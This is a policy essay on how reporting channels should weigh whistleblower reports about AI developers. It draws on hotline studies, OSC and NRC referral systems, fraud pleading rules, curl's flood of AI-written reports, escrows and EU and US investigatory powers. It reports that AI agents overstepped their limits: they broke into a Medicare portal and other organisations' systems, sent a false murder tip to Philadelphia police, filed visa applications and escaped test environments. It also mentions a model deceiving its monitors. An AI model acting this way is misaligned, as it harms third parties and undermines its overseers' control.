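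Stubben and Welch found that companies whose complaint hotlines were used more had less legal trouble. An increase of one standard deviation in hotline use (roughly the typical gap between a company and the average) was associated with 6.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 20.4% less paid in settlements over three years. They took this as a sign that busy hotlines let managers find and fix problems before they reach a court.

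That is plausible, but the study cannot show that the hotlines caused the difference, because a well-run company may both earn its employees' trust and give people fewer reasons to sue.

Lawsuits are also an awkward measure of how well AI developers handle reports, because they reflect only the problems that outsiders discovered. A company that buried a true report and was never caught would look like a success. This matters more when outsiders can see very little, as with an unreleased model. Moreover, most hotline reports are about matters such as harassment or a manager's conduct. A company might handle all of these fairly and still fail when a report threatens its most important launch of the year.

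### What developers found in their own files

Developers can point to more direct evidence from 2026, when they uncovered several incidents that nobody else had noticed. In July, Anthropic reviewed its own test transcripts and found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorised access to another organisation's systems (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). After finding a fourth, it widened the search to roughly 481 million transcripts. An automated scan flagged 9.2 million of them for signs of internet access, and Anthropic then had Claude review those. An outside body would probably be unable to run a search like this without working inside the company.

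In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) disclosed less serious cases, including sensitive forms that Claude had submitted on real websites. The people affected might otherwise never have found out, because a spam filter had stopped the false homicide tip before it reached Philadelphia's investigators and the visa applications had not progressed.

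| Incident | When the model acted | When the developer found it | When it told those affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agent in Australia's Medicare statistics portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | 10 September |
| Claude's false tip to Philadelphia police | 18 July 2026 | 28 September | 7 October |
| Claude's visa applications | 19 in August (sources differ on the year) and one in May 2026 | Late September | 8 October |

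Outside events and requests partly prompted these searches. Anthropic started its July review in response to OpenAI's incident, according to Fortune (2026). That incident was the break-in that Hugging Face had already announced. OpenAI found the Medicare breach during its own review after the same event. Anthropic found its fourth case in August, in transcripts its first search had missed, while assembling material for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. METR's request improved the internal inquiry before METR could study the results.

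The visa applications may also show how long a problem can sit unnoticed in a developer's files. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump's White House Wants Answers* (2026) dates the batch of 19 to August 2025, which would mean Anthropic took about thirteen months to notice it, but HuffPost Greece dates it to August 2026. Anthropic's report would not settle the date, because it named none of the agencies, partly at the request of those affected. The figures came from the State Department.

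A developer that investigates itself also chooses how to describe what it found. Anthropic wrote that the October cases had "minimal real-world impact". The White House called them "unauthorised and fraudulent use of government and other systems", in a statement quoted in Ghaffary's *Anthropic's Claude AI carried out unintended actions on US govt websites*. Both descriptions could be defended, but a reporting channel that received only Anthropic's might have given the report low priority.

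### The Medicare portal

OpenAI's agent in Australia was researching medical spending when it failed to get non-public data from one government institute. It then broke into the Medicare statistics portal run by Services Australia and retrieved both public and non-public data. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, which draws on documents tabled in the Australian parliament, says OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. The company wrote to Services Australia on 10 September, 84 days after the breach and 29 days after that record.

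It sent the email to an inbox for cybersecurity tips from the public, where nobody read it for about a day and a half. Services Australia staff confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

OpenAI explained that it had wanted to give a detailed account once its investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026). Letting the developer investigate first naturally leads to this kind of delay, and a conscientious company could delay as easily as a secretive one. But OpenAI could control only its own agent. It could not repair the portal, and anyone else who discovered the same weakness could have used it while OpenAI investigated. In October its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told an Australian parliamentary inquiry that "it is better to inform, even with partial information", according to The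 Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026).

The email's content seems easier to defend than its timing. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records, and a ministerial briefing on 18 September gave the same assessment. Services Australia could partly check this against its own server logs. An employee who says that managers ignored a warning has no such logs, and neither does the office that receives her report.

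In all these cases the company was investigating what a model had done. That was embarrassing to admit, but nobody had to conclude that a colleague had lied. I expect a developer to be much better at investigating its models than at investigating whether its staff lied, and the 2026 disclosures are evidence only about investigating models. They also cover only the incidents that companies chose to disclose, and if California's complaint against OpenAI is right, there were many more.

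### When the report is about the chief executive

OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. He returned within days, and most of the directors who had removed him left. Two members of the new board, Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, oversaw an inquiry by the law firm WilmerHale. Companies usually investigate an accused executive this way, with directors who were not involved overseeing an outside firm.

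WilmerHale interviewed dozens of people and reviewed more than 30,000 documents. According to the summary OpenAI published in March 2024, trust between Altman and the old board had broken down, the board had acted within its discretion in firing him, and his conduct had not required his removal. The summary also said the board had not fired him over concerns about product safety or security. OpenAI did not publish a full report.

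Helen Toner, one of the directors who had voted to dismiss Altman, said on a podcast in May 2024 that he had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's formal safety processes. In March 2025 the Wall Street Journal's Keach Hagey reported a specific example, in which Altman told Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, that the legal department had said a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, did not need a safety review. When Murati asked the company's top lawyer, he did not confirm this.

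Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's former chief scientist, testified in October 2025 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company that he had written a 52-page memo for the independent directors, which accused Altman of a "consistent pattern of lying". The allegations were more detailed than the public had known, but some were second-hand. Most of the supporting material had come from Murati, and Sutskever acknowledged that he had relied on her for some claims without checking them with the other people involved.

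The summary could still be right, since a board might dismiss a chief executive for dishonesty even if some of the alleged dishonesty concerned safety reviews. But a reader cannot tell from it whether WilmerHale looked into the GPT-4 Turbo allegation or, if it did, whether it found the allegation false, or true but unimportant. OpenAI's staff had an obvious interest in knowing which it was.

Hiring an outside law firm can make a company's inquiry more credible, but it can also make the findings easier to withhold. Debevoise advises companies that outside counsel can add a level of independence and strengthen claims of privilege, the right to keep communications with a lawyer confidential.

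### Sending the allegation to the accused organisation

In a stronger version of this view, the developer still investigates, but an outside body decides when to close the case. That body receives the report, sends the allegation to the developer, and judges its response. The US government has used this arrangement for decades in two quite different settings.

The Office of Special Counsel (OSC) receives disclosures from federal employees about wrongdoing at their own agencies, such as a violation of law or a substantial and specific danger to public health. It has 45 days to decide whether there is a "substantial likelihood" that the information reveals such wrongdoing. If so, the head of the accused agency must investigate and send back a written report, normally within 60 days. In the report, the agency must explain how it investigated, summarise the evidence, list any violations and state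 what it will do about them.

OSC usually gives the employee this report and a chance to comment on it. It then decides whether the findings appear reasonable, and sends the report and the comments to the president and the relevant committees of Congress. OSC cannot investigate the disclosure on its own, so its influence depends on how closely it reads the report and how strongly it objects.

In June 2014 the Special Counsel, Carolyn Lerner, wrote to President Obama to object that the Department of Veterans Affairs kept confirming employees' allegations about its hospitals and then denying that the problems had affected patients. At a facility in Brockton, Massachusetts, the department agreed that a patient in long-term psychiatric care had gone about eight years without a comprehensive psychiatric evaluation, but did not accept that this had affected his care. Lerner could see the pattern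 because she had received answers from many hospitals. A developer's own investigator sees only one company's cases, and someone who files a report sees only their own.

However, OSC's intake threshold is high. Its annual reports show that it refers only a small minority of the disclosures it receives. A federal employee can often attach a memo or an email, but an AI evaluator who has only her memory of what she saw on a screen might not meet the threshold, even if her report is true.

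The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear plants, asks for less at the start. It defines an allegation as a claim of impropriety or inadequacy whose validity nobody has yet established, and it receives a few hundred of them in a typical year. It can inspect a plant itself or ask the plant's operator to investigate and reply. Its staff generally do not ask the operator if doing so could:

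- reveal who made the allegation;
- let the operator compromise an NRC inspection or investigation;
- put the question to the very managers whom the allegation accuses.

NRC staff also consider how well the operator has answered such requests before, and whether the reporter objects. If they ask the operator to investigate, they expect it to choose someone competent who is independent of the group under suspicion. They review the reply and can send inspectors to check it. Federal rules require operators to give the NRC complete and accurate information, so a false answer is itself a violation.

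Even this system has failed badly. In March 2007 a former security manager wrote to the NRC that guards were sleeping on duty at the Peach Bottom nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. The NRC passed the concern to the operator, Exelon, and closed the case after Exelon replied that it could not substantiate the concern. Meanwhile a guard had been filming his colleagues asleep. A New York television station told the NRC about the footage that September, and inspectors then confirmed the allegation.

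Guards who sleep on duty are unlikely to admit it to their employer, so Exelon's inquiry had little chance of finding proof even if the guards had been sleeping. Its failure to find any should have barely lowered the NRC's estimate of the probability that the report was true. The NRC needed to ask how Exelon had investigated before giving its findings any weight.

### The evaluator's report

In the invented case of the evaluator, the ordinary internal channel could work well. Suppose she missed a later run on the final version, and a colleague finds it in the logs and shows it to her. She is satisfied by the end of the week, and nobody outside the company has learned anything about the model.

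Now suppose she was right, and the company asks the person who approved the published table to investigate. He might reply, perhaps sincerely, that the results were "representative of the released model". The company would tell her in its monthly update that it had investigated and taken no action. SB 53 would require the company to show her report and its response to the board within the quarter, but directors who read a two-line summary of a dispute about model versions would have little reason to pursue it.

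An outside body could get a better answer by asking the developer to list every published score with the date of the run, the identifier of the model tested, and the register entry that links the identifier to the released model. It could also require that someone outside the evaluation team prepare the answer, and that the developer first preserve the underlying logs, since anyone who might want to delete them would learn of the inquiry from the question.

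The outside body would need to word its request carefully. If only six people could open the dashboard, mentioning it would let the developer narrow its search for the reporter to those six. Asking for the whole table of scores hides her better but gives the developer more room to answer vaguely. The outside body should let the reporter make that choice, because she would be the one harmed by a mistake.

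The whistleblower should also see the developer's answer, as federal employees usually do, unless that would reveal the developer's secrets. Suppose the developer cites a second run on 3 May. She may remember that the final version did not exist until 10 May, which an outsider could not tell from the document. Or she may see that the run is genuine and withdraw her report.

If she insists that the run never took place, exchanging letters will not resolve the matter. The NRC could send an inspector to the plant, but SB 53 gives neither of California's offices a comparable power to enter a developer's premises and read the original log.

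## The case for acting only on well-supported reports

Inspectors who can visit a developer and read the original log are expensive, and no channel will have many of them. At the EU's AI Office, only three people receive whistleblowers' reports. The argument for a high intake threshold is that a channel with few inspectors should open inquiries only into well-supported reports, because every weak report it pursues delays a strong one.

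A hypothetical example shows how much a threshold could matter. A channel receives 200 reports in a year, of which 20 are true, and has the staff to investigate 12. If it picks the 12 at random, it will investigate about one true report. If it first applies a threshold that screens out 150 of the false reports and, by mistake, five of the true ones, 45 reports remain, and about four of the 12 it picks will be true. The channel has rejected a quarter of the true reports but investigates more than three times as many true reports as it would have without the threshold.

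Inquiries also hurt people who have done nothing wrong. An investigator who asks about a safety test has to ask about the engineers who ran it, and their colleagues will notice. A finding months later that the report was unsubstantiated won't fully repair their reputations. A rival could exploit this by filing an anonymous report just before a competitor's launch, when even a week's delay does damage. A dismissed employee with a grudge could also exploit it, though many people with grudges make accurate reports.

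Vague claims are also hard to investigate. If someone reports only that a company "lies about safety", an investigator can either ask for everything, which the company will fight, or make a general request, which the company can answer with marketing material.

### Who argues for it

Nobody appears to defend this position in full for AI. Even Debevoise, a law firm that advises companies, tells its clients to take vague complaints seriously. The firm does report a tougher attitude at the SEC, whose payments to whistleblowers fell steeply to $60 million in the 2025 fiscal year. Debevoise suggests closer scrutiny of claims as one possible explanation, and notes that the SEC's annual report to Congress highlighted frivolous ones. However, these were claims for reward money, which people file after the SEC has won a case, so they provide little evidence of how many of the original tips were frivolous.

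The AI industry has not made this argument much either. It opposed SB 1047, the California safety bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, mostly because of liability and the effect on openly released models. Some prominent opponents of that bill later approved of SB 53, according to the Institute for Law & AI, which found whistleblower protection less controversial among critics of regulation than one might expect.

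Legislators have also set a high threshold for how severe the reported danger must be. An early draft of SB 53 protected employees only if the risk they reported could kill or seriously injure more than 100 people or cause a billion dollars of damage, in one of four specified ways. The institute gave the example of a model that offers excellent advice on conventional explosives. An employee who reported this would probably not have been protected under the draft, even if the company had lied about its test results. The final law lowered the number of victims to 50. Such rules do not bind the office that reads the report, but an employee may never send one if her lawyer tells her that the risk falls below the threshold.

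Judges have given the fullest defence of a high threshold, in cases that have nothing to do with AI.

### Pleading fraud with particulars

Under the False Claims Act, a private person can sue a company for defrauding the US government and keep a share of what the government recovers. Many of these plaintiffs are employees. Rule 9(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires the plaintiff, like anyone who alleges fraud, to "state with particularity the circumstances" that constitute it. Judges usually take this to mean who did what, when, where and how. The plaintiff may describe in general terms what the defendant knew or intended.

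The rule protects reputations from loose accusations, lets defendants know what they must answer, and stops people from suing first in the hope of finding evidence of fraud in the company's files. All three reasons would apply to a channel for reports about AI developers.

Requiring whistleblowers to give enough information to identify a particular false bill causes trouble for employees who saw only part of a fraud. Cathy Owsley, a nurse at a home-care company, said she had seen documents in which a contractor altered patients' data to increase what the government paid. In 2021 the federal appeals court for the Sixth Circuit accepted that she had described a fraudulent scheme in considerable detail. But it upheld the dismissal of her case, *Owsley v. Fazzi Associates*, because she had not given enough information for the defendants to identify any particular false bill among the hundreds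 or thousands they had presumably sent.

Paul Fabula, a Connecticut ambulance technician, had a similar problem. He alleged that supervisors made crews rewrite their reports so that ambulance trips would look medically necessary. A separate department handled the bills, so he never saw them. In *Chorches v. American Medical Response* (2017), the Second Circuit, which includes Connecticut and New York, let his case proceed. A plaintiff there can satisfy the rule by alleging facts that create a strong inference that the company submitted false bills, provided the information needed to identify those bills is "peculiarly within" the company's knowledge.

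The two courts faced much the same gap in the evidence but disagreed, so an employee's chances may depend on where she sues. The Supreme Court declined to take up the disagreement in October 2022, when it turned away three cases, including Owsley's.

Even the strict version of the rule can be met without documents. Owsley lost because she had not identified the bills, which she could have done without attaching copies. A channel that borrowed the rule would therefore require particulars from a reporter but have no reason to insist on documents.

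Courts also apply the strict version later than intake. A plaintiff under the False Claims Act files her complaint in secret and gives the Justice Department the material evidence she has. The department then has at least 60 days to investigate before the defendant has to respond, and it often takes years. The defendant normally can't argue that the complaint lacks particulars until after that. A channel that demanded the same particulars before looking at a report would be stricter than the courts, since nobody would have investigated first.

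The evaluator in the invented case would probably do better under this rule than Owsley did. She says a published table is false, so everyone can identify the statement she disputes. She can say who published it, when they did so, and why she thinks it is wrong, but she doesn't have the record that would prove it.

### What happened to curl

Inventing the details of a complaint used to be hard work. A language model can now write a long, specific and technically fluent complaint in seconds, and fabricated reports of this kind already burden the people who maintain free software.

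curl is a free program for transferring data over the internet, and a great deal of other software depends on it. Its maintainers used to pay outsiders who found security flaws. Junk reports written with AI became so common during 2025 that the project ended the payments on 1 February 2026. By April the problem had changed completely, according to *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), a post on the blog of curl's lead developer, Daniel Stenberg. Almost every report still showed signs of AI, but most were now very good. The maintainers confirmed a real vulnerability in 15–16% of them, at least as high a share as in 2024. The reports also arrived at about twice the rate of 2025.

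So the project had a harder problem than junk reports. It first tried a pause, and *curl summer of bliss* (2026) announced that nobody would read any vulnerability reports in July. *What the bliss taught us* (2026) later said the month had gone "fine". But by late October the maintainers were getting about ten new reports a day and had thirteen confirmed vulnerabilities waiting, as Stenberg (2026) wrote in *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026*. If the share of real vulnerabilities had not changed since April, one or two of each day's ten reports were genuine.

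Some people told Stenberg to ignore anything written with AI. He replied in *ignore the slop* (2026) that the reports were typically accurate, though much too wordy, and that ignoring a real flaw because a machine had found it would leave users exposed.

The project chose to sort reports by severity instead. From 26 October, people had to post minor and moderate flaws in public, where anyone could help assess them, and curl kept its private channel for serious ones. More than 90% of reports in recent years had quickly proved less than serious. Stenberg was not worried that someone would post a serious flaw in public by mistake, because reporters almost never understate what they have found. In *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* (2026), Stenberg also explains that the project could not dismiss every minor report, because if curl refuses to list a genuine flaw in the public catalogue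 of vulnerabilities, the finder can appeal and another body will list it.

Google reacted more bluntly and stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities in its open-source programme after invalid AI-generated ones overwhelmed its reviewers, according to Markovic (2026), in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. This is hard to reconcile with curl's experience, though Google may have attracted worse reports, perhaps because it was still offering money.

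A channel for reports about AI developers can expect the same flood, and its reviewers will find claims harder to check. A curl maintainer can test a claim on her own computer because the code is public, but no reviewer in California or Brussels can do that with a claim about an unreleased model. Closing for a month would also do more harm, because a developer's logs might not last that long, whereas a flaw that was in curl's code on 1 July was still there in August.

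Sorting by severity would transfer well, provided that those running the channel judge severity themselves. A rule against reports written with AI would not transfer well, because it would shut out an engineer who used a chatbot to tidy up her English or to disguise her writing style, a sensible precaution for someone who wants to stay anonymous.

### The tip to the Philadelphia police

The false homicide tip of July 2026 is a different kind of warning, because nobody had asked for the tip. Anthropic had Claude Haiku 4.5 make up and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. The model's instructions forbade logging in, entering personal data or submitting anything destructive, but not filling in forms, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. One page was on a police website about unsolved murders. The model wrote that it recalled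 seeing someone who matched the description near the street named on the page, at around the same time, and ended with "Please contact me if this information is relevant."

Khaleej Times' *Anthropic AI model sent fake murder tip to Philadelphia police* (2026) reports that the police spam filter caught the message, but officials did not explain why.

The reason the filter rejected the message matters to anyone who would copy the filter. It worked well if it detected a technical trace of automation, but if it rejected the message for being vague, it might also have discarded a real witness's report, since a nervous person who saw someone near a murder scene could easily write the same three sentences.

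Everything in the tip could have come from the page the model was reading when it wrote it. A channel can check for this at intake by asking whether a report includes any fact that the reporter could have learned only by being there. If it does not, the channel can write back with a question, which takes little effort. A model in a test run that ended weeks ago will probably not reply, but a person may, and can add details that a witness would know, such as what someone was wearing.

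Threats of punishment would have made no difference here. Laws against false reports deter people who know they are lying, and no person knew this report existed until Anthropic found it ten weeks later.

### Details in place of documents

A high threshold excludes people who cannot lawfully take documents, and at an AI developer that is nearly everyone.

This weakens the arithmetic case for a threshold, which works only if true reports pass more often than false ones. A channel that requires copies selects for people who were willing to break a rule or happened to have been sent the file, neither of which has much to do with whether they are right. In the example of the 200 reports, a threshold that removed true and false reports at the same rate would still leave about one true report among the channel's 12 inquiries.

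If only documents could start an inquiry, developers would also have an incentive to restrict access to their documents, because they could avoid inquiries by doing so. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, objected to a proposal that seemed to protect employees who reported a danger only if the company had broken its own policies. This would similarly have given companies a reason to adopt weaker policies.

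The best reply is that support can take other forms. An employee who remembers well can give a channel most of what it needs:

- the name of the system where she saw the record, and roughly when she looked;
- the exact statement that she believes is false, and where the company made it;
- what she saw herself, kept apart from what a colleague told her;
- who else could have seen the same thing;
- when the record might be deleted, if she knows;
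- what record would show that she is mistaken.

The last of these, what evidence would prove the report wrong, is the most useful and the one reporters are least likely to volunteer. The evaluator could say that a later run on the released version, dated before publication, would prove her wrong. An investigator then knows what to ask for, and the company can quickly clear itself if it is innocent.

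A language model could invent every item on the list, but invented details tend to fail when somebody checks them, and the channel can check some of them without involving the developer. It can check whether the published table contains the score she quotes and whether the model was released when she says it was. A former employee of the company might recognise the name of the dashboard. A stranger trying to smear the company would struggle to get all of this right, although a malicious insider would not.

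The channel needs these details to judge the report, but it should not give the developer any that could identify her.

### Waiting for a second reporter

Two people who independently report the same thing are much more convincing than one. Employees who have each seen a problem may nevertheless all stay quiet, because each is afraid of being the only one to speak. Ian Ayres and Cait Unkovic proposed a way round this in *Information Escrows* (2012), a law review article whose main example was sexual harassment. Adapted to an AI developer, their escrow would work like this:

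1. An employee writes down what she saw and deposits it with an agent outside the company. The deposit carries a date, and she sets the condition for releasing it, such as one other deposit about the same matter.
2. The agent keeps it sealed. The company does not learn that it exists, and neither does the regulator.
3. A second employee, who does not know about the first, makes a deposit of his own.
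4. The agent compares the two and finds that they concern the same conduct.
5. The agent sends both to the channel, which now has two dated accounts that neither author could have fitted to the other's.

If nobody deposits a second report, the first stays sealed and the person who filed it is no worse off than if she had kept quiet. Callisto, an American nonprofit, has run a similar matching service for survivors of sexual assault at universities.

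Some invented numbers illustrate how much a second report can add. Suppose that 5% of published safety results come from the wrong version of a model. An employee who can see the dashboard has a 20% chance of reporting this error if it happened, and a 2% chance of mistakenly reporting it if it did not. One report raises the probability of the error from 5% to about 34%. A second raises it to about 84% if the second employee formed his view separately, but adds almost nothing if he is repeating what the first employee told him.

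An escrow would keep many true reports from ever coming out. If five other people could have seen the dashboard and each has a 20% chance of making a deposit, the chance that at least one does so is about 67%, so about a third of true reports would stay sealed for good. With only two other witnesses, nearly two-thirds would. An escrow would therefore work worst for the most secret projects, which have the fewest witnesses and which outsiders know least about.

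The logs may expire while the report is in escrow. A reporter could guard against this by having the escrow agent release her account on a fixed date even if no matching report has arrived, but she would have to guess how long the developer keeps its logs. An escrow is unsuitable for reporting an imminent danger.

Matching would also be harder than in harassment cases, where two people need only name the same man. One engineer might complain about "the May bio evals" and another about a wrong identifier in a release table. The agent would have to read the deposits and have enough technical knowledge to see that both describe the same problem. It would then hold secrets that rivals, journalists and the developer's lawyers would like to see.

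### Asking an expert first

An employee may be sure of what she saw but unsure whether it matters. AIWI's Third Opinion service is for people in this position. As AIWI has described it, someone at a frontier developer sends a question through an anonymous tool, leaving out anything confidential. AIWI helps her word it and looks for independent experts who can answer. She gets their views and decides for herself what to do next.

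The evaluator could consult an expert without naming her company or the model. She could ask how much the results of a biological-weapons test might change between two late versions of the same model, and whether developers normally repeat the test before release. The expert might tell her that the final weeks of training sometimes change a model's behaviour a lot, or that developers often test an earlier version and say so in a footnote. She could then look for the footnote and, if she found it, might drop the matter without anyone having to investigate.

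This kind of advice improves reports before they arrive and saves the channel time without shutting anyone out. But the expert cannot confirm that the evaluator read the dashboard correctly. An expert who says the problem would be serious if it were real has not said whether it is real, so a channel would be wrong to treat her opinion as evidence of the facts. Confidential information also has to be left out, so the expert may have to say that the answer depends on the missing details.

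With all this help, the evaluator's report has a good chance of meeting a demanding threshold. She can name the dashboard, the table and the record that would refute her. A colleague may have made a matching deposit, and an expert has told her that the difference could matter. But suppose she remembers only that the version beside the scores looked wrong. She can't recall the identifier, the one colleague who also saw it has said nothing, and the expert wants to know how far apart the two versions were. A channel that required good support would close her report, even though the log that could settle it was still on the company's server.

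## The case for acting on reasonable belief and making the developer produce the evidence

The evaluator who cannot recall the version identifier has still told the channel which table she distrusts, what made her doubt it, and which log would settle the question. She could hardly know more without copying files she isn't allowed to copy. A channel that acts on reasonable belief would open an inquiry based on her report and make the company supply the remaining evidence.

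Reasonable belief, the test that many laws use to protect reporters from retaliation, would become the intake threshold. A report based on a half-remembered screen would meet it if the reporter could explain what she saw and why it bothered her, but a feeling that the company must be hiding something would not be enough.

The main argument is that the developer can usually find the record with far less effort than the reporter can. A wrongly accused company also benefits, because one log entry clears it far better than a letter calling the report unsubstantiated. Developers would also have a reason to keep orderly records, because they would need them to defend themselves.

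Only the duty to produce evidence moves to the developer. If the developer hands over everything relevant and the matter is still unclear, the report has not met the threshold for a finding and the channel cannot uphold it.

### From a preservation order to the model itself

A preservation order, which forbids the developer from deleting certain records, is the mildest power a reporting channel can have. It is hard to specify which records to keep without knowing how the company names its files. American companies must preserve relevant records even without an order once they reasonably expect a lawsuit, but a report to a regulator might not lead them to expect one.

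California's SB 53 includes one small retention duty. A developer that redacts a safety document it has to publish must keep the unredacted text for five years. The duty covers the redacted passages but not the test logs they are based on.

An information request goes further. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a provider of general-purpose models to hand over its technical documentation and anything else needed to check its compliance. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* explains that each request must give its legal basis and purpose, identify the information, set a deadline, and warn of fines for incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers. The company still chooses which documents fit the description, and may answer a request for "evaluation results" with a polished summary. It has less choice if the Commission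 asks for the register of test runs in April and May.

Investigators who can compel testimony can ask follow-up questions and learn things that nobody wrote down, such as why a manager approved a table. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer-protection law, can issue a "civil investigative demand" for documents, written answers or sworn testimony without first going to court. If the company refuses, the FTC has to ask a judge to enforce the demand. An individual witness may decline to answer if the answer could incriminate her, but a company cannot withhold its records on that ground. The AI Act's articles on general-purpose models give regulators no comparable power to question engineers under oath.

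The most intrusive power is direct access to the model. Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, if the information it has received is insufficient or if it needs to investigate a systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026), in force since 10 August, evaluators may get the source code, the weights, the machines that host the model, and the means to inspect and change its internal state while it runs. Their access can match or exceed that of the company's own staff.

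The Commission can also make the provider switch off logging of the evaluators' activity where necessary to keep the evaluation confidential. This could protect a reporter, because investigators could check the test she complained about without the company learning which test they checked.

Access to a model mainly shows how it behaves. It doesn't show who approved a misleading table, and no one can retest an earlier version that the company has deleted.

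Article 101 backs these powers with fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act enforcement phase begins*, 2026). *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower cap of 1% for companies that ignore a request or refuse access, but Article 101 applies the 3% cap to both. In urgent cases, the Commission can also order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens formal proceedings.

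### What the demands of 2026 have produced

Until August 2026, European regulators could examine a frontier model only if its developer let them. That spring, The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reported that OpenAI had offered the Commission access to a new cybersecurity model, while the Commission had met with Anthropic four or five times about its Mythos model without getting access.

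The AI Office gained its powers on 2 August and sent its first binding requests late that month. Some went to developers of the most advanced models and concerned security, outside evaluation and monitoring after release. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

OpenAI and Anthropic told the Commission privately about their agents' break-ins before announcing them, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Both then volunteered documents. The AI Office found these insufficient and sent the two companies formal requests, according to a Euronews report cited in *AI must remain under human direction* (Constantin, 2026).

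KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the Commission wanted to know how many incidents there had been, whether they had affected European companies, and how the two developers had changed their risk assessments since. It dates the developers' replies to 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings in December or January. A spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission had sent requests and was assessing the replies.

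Four months after the AI Office gained its powers, it has answers that nobody outside has seen, and it has announced neither a fine nor an evaluation of either company's models. That is not especially slow for a regulator, but it is slow compared with automatic deletion or the few months between frontier models.

The developers may also dispute whether the Act applies, because it exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market. The exemption does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but MLex (2026) found it unclear how that limit would apply to a model that escapes from a supposedly contained test. A Commission official quoted in Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* said the rules do not apply during the test phase, but do once a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging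 Face. Bloomberg's sources suggested instead treating the break-ins as a failure to assess risk during internal research.

If the courts adopt the narrower reading, the AI Office will have its weakest powers over unreleased models, which outsiders know least about. If an employee reported that one of these models had deceived its monitors but had not yet reached anyone else's computer, the office might be unable to demand the logs.

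The US FTC confirmed at the end of September that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic civil investigative demands of more than 50 pages each, according to PYMNTS's *FTC Subpoenas AI Companies Over Security Breaches Amid Shifting White House Policy*. The demands covered security incidents and safeguards, as well as marketing materials and privacy policies, and the agency also planned to question senior executives (Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*). Later that month it demanded testimony from executives at Anthropic and at other companies it did not name, according to Asianet Newsable's *US FTC Escalates AI Safety Investigation, Demands Testimony From Anthropic Executives*. The FTC has published no findings.

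California's subpoena to OpenAI gives the best public indication of how much more investigators can learn by compelling a developer to produce evidence. If the Attorney General's complaint is right, investigators learned of about three times as many loss-of-control incidents as OpenAI had disclosed.

All these inquiries followed break-ins that the developer or the victim had already made public. None is known to have begun with an employee reporting something her company denied, so the powers are untested in the case where a whistleblower would need them most.

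### When the evidence does not arrive

If a developer refuses to produce a record or says it no longer exists, an investigator has to decide whether to draw an adverse inference, meaning a conclusion against a party because it failed to keep or produce evidence it controlled.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive (Directive 2024/2853), which covers software, including AI systems, has an unusually strong rule for making manufacturers produce evidence. An injured person who sues must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence it has, as far as this is necessary and proportionate. If the manufacturer does not comply, the court presumes that the product was defective unless the manufacturer proves otherwise. The injured person does not have to show that the manufacturer withheld the evidence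 in bad faith.

The directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a draft law in December 2025. People sue under national law, and if their country misses the deadline, they generally can't rely on the directive itself against a private company. A model released before the deadline stays under the old rules, though companies and claimants may well dispute which rules cover models that developers keep updating.

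The directive would not help the evaluator because it compensates people for death, injury, damaged property or lost data, and she has suffered none of these. The European Commission had proposed a separate AI Liability Directive that would have let people seek evidence about high-risk AI systems before they sued, but in 2025 it decided to withdraw the proposal. That directive would also have required a potential claim for damages.

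American federal courts are more forgiving of lost electronic evidence. Under Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can act only after finding that a party had a duty to preserve the information, failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and lost information that cannot be restored or replaced. If the loss harmed the other side's case, the judge may order measures to repair the harm. The judge may tell a jury to presume that the lost information was unfavourable only if the party intended to deprive its opponent of it.

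Courts therefore cannot impose the harshest sanctions for carelessness alone, and a developer faces no sanction if a log expired on schedule before anyone expected a lawsuit. The European rule might not help in that case either, since a defendant no longer has deleted evidence at its disposal. Both systems leave a developer some advantage from keeping its logs for only a short time.

SB 53 shifts the burden of proof in retaliation lawsuits. The employee must first show that her protected disclosure probably contributed to the developer's decision to punish her. The developer must then prove by "clear and convincing evidence", a considerably higher standard, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons unrelated to her disclosure.

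This rule could force a company to open its personnel files, but it does not help establish whether the reported danger was real. It also applies only if the whistleblower told the Attorney General, a federal authority, a manager or a colleague with power to investigate. OpenAI accuses the three researchers it dismissed in October of sharing information with an outside safety organisation, and they could not invoke the rule for that.

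### Two fights over conversation logs

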